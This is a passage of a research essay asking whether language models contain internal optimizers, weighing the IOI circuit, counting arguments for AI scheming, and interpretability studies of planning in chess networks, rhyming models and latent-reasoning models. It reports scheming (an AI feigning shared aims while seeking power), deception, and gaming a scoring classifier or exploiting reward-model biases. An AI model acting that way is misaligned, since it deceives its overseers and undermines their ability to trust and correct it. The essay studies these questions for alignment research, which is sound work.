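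The post also makes falsifiable predictions. One is that networks trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) will learn heuristics instead of the standard algorithms. Another is that GPT-3 would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, even though the same search algorithm could handle both. A commenter expected a network with enough layers to learn one of the standard knapsack algorithms, and the reply was that such a result would considerably change the view argued in the post.

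Tests like these are more informative than IOI because search would help with the task. Researchers have since found look-ahead in some models on tasks that call for it.

### Optimizers that consist of heuristics

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* supports premise 2 but gives a reason to reject premise 3. It describes a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. With no time to work through the possibilities, the grandmaster relies on heuristics, many of which came from careful search in earlier games. Given more time, the same player might look a few moves ahead, using heuristics to rule out most of the options.

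The post predicts that neural networks work in a similar way, using a complicated stack of heuristics that includes parts of a search. Some layers might simulate an action and a later layer might evaluate it, while the residual stream carries information about the situation. No sharp line would separate models with an internal optimizer from models without one. GPT-2 would do a little optimization and GPT-3 somewhat more, but neither would do enough for meaningful long-term planning.

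If this is right, researchers could correctly describe every head in a circuit as following a narrow rule and still miss a search that the heads carry out together. To find it, they would need to study how the heads interact. They have done this in some detail for IOI, and the interactions look like a fixed routine. But this doesn't rule out a search built from similar parts on another task.

A definition of search that is too broad causes a different problem. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* acknowledges that one could call attention itself a search, since it scans many inputs and gives some more weight. By that standard, the name movers search for a name in every IOI sentence, and premise 1 is false. The post calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers and focuses instead on whether a model can form long-term plans that might have catastrophic results.

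The argument therefore depends on using "optimizer" in the same sense throughout. If the word means clean search, premise 3 is reasonable, but the conclusion rules out only a kind of search that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* already considered unlikely. If it also includes planning through heuristics, the conclusion would be more reassuring, but we could no longer infer it from the presence of heuristics.

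The word "heuristic" raises a similar problem. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* defines a heuristic as any simple, local function that people can interpret, such as looking up a fact or combining two features. Scoring a possible move could count as a heuristic, so the definition doesn't exclude search. The author concedes that one can break almost any computation into heuristics, given an unlimited number of them.

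A critic of the post made the related point that a single logic gate is easy to understand, but a computer containing a huge number of them is not. The critic suggested adding limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others below it. The author preferred to do more experiments before committing to such specific limits.

In a separate discussion, another commenter disagreed with the author about how to interpret GPT-4's performance on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in ordinary text, so a model that relied only on familiar patterns should do best there. GPT-4 did unusually well on a shift of 13, but it also did better on short shifts than on long ones, as it would if it moved one letter at a time and sometimes made mistakes.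 The commenter saw this as partly algorithmic reasoning. The author replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving one letter along and a limited ability to repeat it. These could be two descriptions of the same process, so a model that uses this heuristic may also be following an algorithm.

### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) challenges the idea that an AI system has an inner goal that explains its behavior. The paper responds to Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power for its own purposes. The report discusses an argument based on counting possible goals. Many different goals could lead a capable system to scheme and therefore do well in training, while a system that didn't scheme would need fairly specific goals to do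 equally well. All else being equal, training would then seem more likely to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning implies that neural networks should fail to generalise. Their example is a network trained on addition problems using 992 of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers on others, yet the network also did well on new problems. Counting possible functions is therefore a poor guide to what training produces unless we know how training selects among them.

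One defence of the argument is that goals come first and explain behaviour, so counting goals makes sense even if counting behaviours doesn't. Belrose and Pope call this view "goal realism". In its simplest form, a system has a goal slot and a separate engine for achieving goals, and changing the slot's contents redirects the engine. They prefer "goal reductionism", in which a system learns many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and people may find it useful to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

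The IOI circuit fits goal reductionism well. Researchers have not found a part of GPT-2 small that represents the aim of naming the person who receives the drink and directs the rest of the model, although we could describe the model as trying to do this. However, this is evidence about one behaviour, and goal reductionism is a claim about goals in general.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a separate goal slot would be inefficient. To pursue any goal someone might put in the slot, a system would have to retain information that is useless for its current goal and avoid shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a network for particular tasks does little to encourage either.

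Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an internal objective might not pursue it coherently. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the risk that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. They think that a larger $N$ would lead the system to plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than to the increasingly clever ways of avoiding lawsuits that we might expect, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

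If premise 3 fails, this example provides another argument against dangerous optimizers, because a model could contain a search process without flexibly pursuing the search's objective across different situations. But a system that never operates would still be a serious failure, and the example doesn't rule out internal objectives that work better than this classifier.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their critics had several objections, some of which also apply to the reconstructed argument.

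Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, argued that the comparison with generalisation should count programs rather than functions. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Many functions pass through those points and do something else elsewhere. But a program for a straight line is short, which leaves plenty of room to add comments and other material that doesn't change what it does. A program that memorises every point leaves less room. The straight-line program therefore has more versions, so the counting argument correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

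Steven Byrnes similarly described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same argument. He acknowledged that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. This counts against scheming, although Byrnes thought it might count for very little.

Most of Carlsmith's reply was about counting, simplicity and what training tends to favour, but it also briefly defended explanations that appeal to goals. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and they mentally represent that aim and how the ticket will help them achieve it. Carlsmith worried that goal reductionism could miss this kind of explanation. Another critic noted that people can scheme, so anyone who argues that AI systems won't have the necessary internal goals has to say how those systems differ from people. The same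 challenge applies to premise 3, because if human brains also consist of many small mechanisms, finding them in a language model can't show that it has no goals.

Belrose and Pope's side later clarified that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. They included the section on goal realism as a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of the counting argument.

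One critic worried mainly about the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to achieve results over many steps. The critic considered deceptive goals unlikely, though possible, in models trained only for prediction, such as GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit is therefore evidence about a kind of system this critic already considered relatively safe, and weaker evidence about systems trained to pursue long-term results.

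*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a position between the two sides. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The question has no single correct answer until we specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint from anywhere inside the circle.

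The post's author thinks that counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence gets weaker as the counting moves further from how training works. In the comments, the author gave an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce legs, but natural selection has often produced intelligent animals that have them. We need to know about the selection process before we can draw a strong conclusion from the number of possibilities.

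### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The IOI result also needs a clear account of what we would expect to see under each possibility. There are at least two versions of the claim that a language model has an internal optimizer:

- **Strong hypothesis:** every prediction passes through one objective-driven process.
- **Weak hypothesis:** such a process exists, and the model uses it when it helps.

If the strong hypothesis is true, the process should run when the model completes a sentence about Mary and John, and a detailed study would probably find some sign of it. If the weak hypothesis is true, the model would probably not need the process for such an easy task, so we should expect to find only simple mechanisms.

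Bayes' rule lets us work out how much the evidence should change our confidence in each one. Let $H$ be either hypothesis, $N$ the alternative that the model has no such process, and $E$ the finding that IOI relies on many simple mechanisms without any sign of search. If we compare $H$ only with $N$, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

The figures that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose that before seeing the evidence, we consider $H$ and $N$ equally likely, and that the finding has a probability of 0.95 if there is no optimizer. Under the strong hypothesis, we might give the finding a probability of 0.1, since researchers could have missed the process in the MLPs or in the many paths that the circuit leaves out. The result is

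$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.10$$

Under the weak hypothesis, we might give the finding a probability of 0.9, slightly below the figure for no optimizer, because a model might occasionally use its search process even on an easy task:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.49$$

The same evidence lowers the strong hypothesis from 50% to about 10%, but the weak one only to about 49%. Someone with a different starting point would end up with different figures, but the evidence would still affect the two hypotheses very differently:

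| Probability before the evidence | Strong hypothesis afterwards | Weak hypothesis afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 3% | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 49% |
| 80% | 30% | 79% |

The result for the strong hypothesis depends on how likely researchers were to miss an optimizer. If we raise the probability of the finding under that hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.4, a prior of 50% falls only to about 30%. A thorough study of the MLPs that also found no search would justify a value below 0.4 and strengthen the evidence against the hypothesis.

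Studying more tasks like IOI would do little to test the weak hypothesis. With the same illustrative figures, lowering its probability from 50% to below 10% would take 41 independent studies. In practice, it could take more, because the studies would not be independent. A model that doesn't use its search process to choose between two names probably won't use it for other easy tasks either.

A task on which search gives a clear advantage would be a much better test. Suppose a study of such a task had a 0.3 probability of finding no search if the weak hypothesis were true, and a 0.95 probability if there were no optimizer. Finding no search would then lower the probability of the weak hypothesis from 50% to 24%, about as much as 21 independent studies of tasks like IOI that found no search.

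## Tasks that call for looking ahead: what has been found inside models

Some tasks reward a model for working out later steps before it commits to the first one. In chess, giving up a knight makes sense only because of the moves that follow, and a line of verse may have to end in a rhyme that is still several words away. IOI doesn't require looking ahead, because the prompt stops just before the answer. Researchers have looked inside models on several tasks that do. In each case, we can use Hubinger and colleagues' definition to look for an objective that the model represents, a set of candidates, and a comparison of the candidates against the objective.

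### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the tree search. This network gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. It is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 small, and is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

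In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If Leela gives up the knight because this leads to checkmate, it should be using information about h4 when it chooses the first move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. This removed many positions that simple pattern recognition could handle. For patching, they changed one detail of each position, such as adding or removing a piece, choosing changes that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network.

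The third move's destination square was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Attention head 12.12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Zeroing the one attention weight that connects those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and did far more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

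Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Of Leela's 360 heads, 78 attend along the paths that a knight, bishop or rook can take. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the move's destination square. Such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

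These findings all concern a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues reserved the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this with 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. The network therefore represents at least two candidate lines, and later moves in each affect its choice. However, the comparison may happen only at the output, where the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1.

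Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the network's limit. Head 12.12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while head 12.17 is more active in longer lines that don't. But the same heads respond to similar patterns of squares at different distances into the future, so Leela doesn't seem to have learned a separate rule for each distance. Cruz could not rule out that all this is sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning.

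### Right moves that the network drops

Look-ahead in chess involves candidate moves and some comparison between them, but the objective is harder to find. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give a reason to doubt that Leela chooses whichever move its look-ahead favours. They applied the network's output stage to its internal values after each layer, skipping the later layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle or late layer but not in the final output.

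They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier experiments on them. The look-ahead still worked. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and in 61.6% of cases the single weight in head 12.12 mattered more than all the others in that head. But 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead.

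Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. They tested this by shifting the network's internal values in a direction that put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved, so the preference for safety helps in some positions.

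Leela's policy is trained to imitate the results of tree search, and on the forgotten puzzles that search would have put an average of 93.1% of the training target on the right move, so the training objective doesn't explain the failures. The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after the right move and after the network's own choice, it rated the right move higher in 97.0% of cases. So Leela can evaluate the two outcomes correctly, but the single pass that chooses the move doesn't reliably select the one that leads to the higher-rated position.

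This looks like a look-ahead mechanism that heuristics sometimes override. It is closer to an optimizer than anything in the IOI circuit. But nobody has shown that the policy represents winning as a goal, or that changing the goal would redirect the look-ahead. A search built only for chess could work without a goal that researchers can swap.

A learned plan can also have a limited reach. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. On a level enlarged to 40 by 40 squares, the network's plan decayed and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

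### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Chess networks learn from games in which good moves depend on later moves. Evidence of planning is more surprising in a language model, which learns mainly by predicting the next word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

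Lindsey and colleagues broke down the model's internal values into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that fit "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

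The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The insertions worked only at the line break, which is good evidence that the model stores a plan there and writes towards it. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

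The model has candidates here, but there is less evidence that it evaluates them against an objective. After a first line ending in "fall", inserting "green" made the model write "And all the world is wet and green", which doesn't rhyme. If the model checked its plan against the need to rhyme, it should have rejected "green", unless the intervention overwhelmed the check. The result looks more like a stored target that shapes later words than a search for the best ending.

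### Does planning depend on size?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model represents a later word, and that representation causes the model to produce the word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that come before the later word. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" if it is going to say "accountant".

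The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. On sentences that models got wrong, multiplying the activity of such features by five made the right article much more likely, even in the middle-sized models. These models therefore had the beginnings of the mechanism but often didn't activate it strongly enough.

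Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line switched the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but those words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models seemed to generate most of the line without a plan and then retrieve the earlier rhyme sound near the end.

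Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and came to a different conclusion. They averaged the internal values at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference as the model wrote. This changed the rhyme in every model, including the smallest. They then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to supply a new final word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words in between must have been leading towards it.

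The studies tested backward planning differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and their changes to it, so a model could find the new rhyme whatever the intermediate words were. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes small adjustments to those words easier to detect.

But steering a model at its first rhyme word doesn't show that it has stored a plan. It may have changed what later words find when they look back at the first line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate these possibilities by patching internal values at two places, the first rhyme word and the line break. The table shows how often the second line took on the other prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer at that place:

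| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. In the others, it had almost no effect on the writing, so probes alone are weak evidence that a model plans. The patching results come from just five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to matter much.

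Size doesn't explain this difference, because the model with 70 billion parameters showed no such effect. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma2 9B, a much smaller model. Larger models may be better at planning, but the model family also affects whether they store a plan and where they store it.

The mechanism is more like the IOI circuit than a general planner. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried about 90% of the rhyme effect at the line break. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced 59 to 93% of the steering effect in four example couplets to two heads. Those heads contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question, a task that relied on a different head and the final MLPs. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe planning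 in Qwen-3 as piecemeal, with separate circuits for separate tasks.

### A small workspace above automatic processing

A model could also have a single place where many kinds of reasoning meet. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations of words that the model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. They measured how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. They then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

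$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying the model's internal values by $J_\ell$ and then applying its normal output stage gives a ranked list of words. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged over prompts, it captures what a representation generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they found this way the J-space.

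The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither number. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

The most informative experiment replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, the model then named French as the language, "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and the franc as the country's old currency. But it kept writing in Spanish when it simply continued the passage, so the change redirected several kinds of deliberate answer without affecting routine prediction.

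Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work call the finding a landmark. They also point out differences from the brain, where activity keeps circulating between regions, and ask for evidence that items compete for a place in the workspace. Further analyses then showed that early layers can represent an ambiguous input in more than one way, while the J-space quickly settles on a single interpretation. The J-space seems to hold about six distinct ideas at a time. The commentary also includes Nanda's replication of some of the findings in a model with public weights.

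This is the strongest evidence that a language model uses one mechanism for many tasks, but it is not evidence of search. The experiment with Spanish and French changed a fact the model was reasoning about, not a goal. The J-space sometimes contains words that suggest an aim. For example, it contained "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers. These could be part of an objective, but to show that the model contains an optimizer, researchers would also have to find the options it scores against that objective.

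The workspace also complicates the view that models are patchworks of heuristics. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, a model can have both many automatic processes and a small shared system for flexible reasoning. Completing a sentence about Mary and John is probably routine enough for the automatic processes alone, at least in a model as capable as Sonnet 4.5.

### Changing an answer without writing anything

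Some newer models, called latent-reasoning models, can reason for longer without producing text. They pass their internal values through the same layers many times before answering, so they can reuse one procedure at every step. This removes two of the obstacles to search in an ordinary transformer: the fixed number of layers and the need to learn each step separately.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a block of four layers. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so its output stage can produce an answer after any of them. They gave it 260 questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability of each answer over 30 repetitions.

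At first, the model spread its probability over all four options. One option then became the most likely, and the model either stayed with it or switched to another. When asked how biologists classify starfish, it first gave "fish" the highest probability and later "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking only if each answer had led for at least three consecutive steps. By that standard, the model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest.

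In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but a third is a fairer baseline because there were only three wrong answers to rank. The result is still well above chance. The model explored for 54% more steps when the wrong answers were plausible instead of obviously unrelated, and it never settled firmly on an option when none was right.

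There are clearly candidates here, and the model's preference among them changes as it computes. But the question supplied the candidates, so the model didn't have to generate them. Cui and Ye recorded the model's changing answers without intervening in its internal values, so they could not tell whether it was evaluating each option or gradually accumulating evidence, with a shallow association acting faster than a deeper one. Only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. The higher accuracy doesn't show that switching improved the model's answers, since the model may switch on different kinds of questions.

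Of the results so far, this one most resembles search over options in a language model. There is still no objective, unless we count a general tendency towards the right answer, which any well-trained classifier has.

### Gradient descent in activations

Gradient descent is an optimization procedure by any definition, so a transformer that ran it internally would be a much clearer case. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers do this when they learn from examples in a prompt. Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to fit a linear model, $y = Wx$. One step of gradient descent changes $W$ by

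$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $N$ the number of examples. A transformer can't change its own weights while it reads a prompt, but it doesn't need to. Changing $W$ has the same effect on the errors as leaving $W$ alone and changing the targets:

$$(W+\Delta W)x_j - y_j = Wx_j - (y_j - \Delta W x_j)$$

The correction to each target is a sum over the examples, weighted by how well $x_i$ matches $x_j$:

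$$\Delta W x_j = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

An attention head computes much the same thing, with $x_j$ as the query, $x_i$ as the key and the error as the value. The main difference is that ordinary attention applies a softmax to the matches.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer without softmax on such problems, and it learned this procedure. Its predictions responded to changes in the input exactly as gradient descent's did. Transformers with more layers did better than plain gradient descent, and the researchers could match them only by adding an adjustable setting to it. Transformers with softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely.

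A sceptical reply accepted the one-layer result but objected to extending it to GPT models, which aren't trained to fit lines to numbers. Jenner and colleagues pointed out a similar limitation in 2024. When a GPT model sees a list of countries and capitals ending with Germany, it already has the information that Berlin is the capital. The examples mainly indicate which kind of answer to give, and it isn't clear what quantity gradient descent would reduce.

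The same reply criticized a second paper more harshly, one which claimed that GPT models do learn from prompts this way. That paper rewrote attention without a softmax as a gradient update. But if any such layer can be rewritten like this, the rewriting isn't evidence of what a particular model has learned. The paper also compared learning from a prompt with ordinary training, but it restricted the training so that the two would resemble each other.

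Even the one-layer result fits the 2019 definition awkwardly. The process improves one solution by following the gradient and never compares separate candidates, though we could reasonably count this as a search through possible values of $W$. The objective, a small squared error, is implicit in the form of the update and has no separate representation that a researcher could change. In the one-layer model, the whole "optimization" is a single step, a fixed calculation like that of any other attention layer.

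### What GPT-2 small could not have shown

Leela's network is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size doesn't explain why the IOI circuit lacks search. The difference in training is a better explanation. Leela learned to reproduce the results of a search through future moves, while GPT-2 small learned to predict the next word on web pages, where simpler methods remove most of the error. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models learn to plan only after exhausting those simpler methods.

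A better task might not have revealed planning in GPT-2 small. The smallest model to show any planning in the rhyme studies has about eight times as many parameters, and Qwen-3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters could not even choose "an" in anticipation of "accountant". If GPT-2 small had also failed on couplets, we would have learned little about larger models.

The IOI trace also worked backwards from the scores for "Mary" and "John", so it could detect only processes that affected the choice between those names. If GPT-2 small had stored something at "to" for use later in the text, such as what John might do after handing over the drink, the trace would have missed it because it would not have affected those scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores this kind of information when it plans a rhyme at a line break, and researchers found it because they traced a word that the model had not yet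 written.
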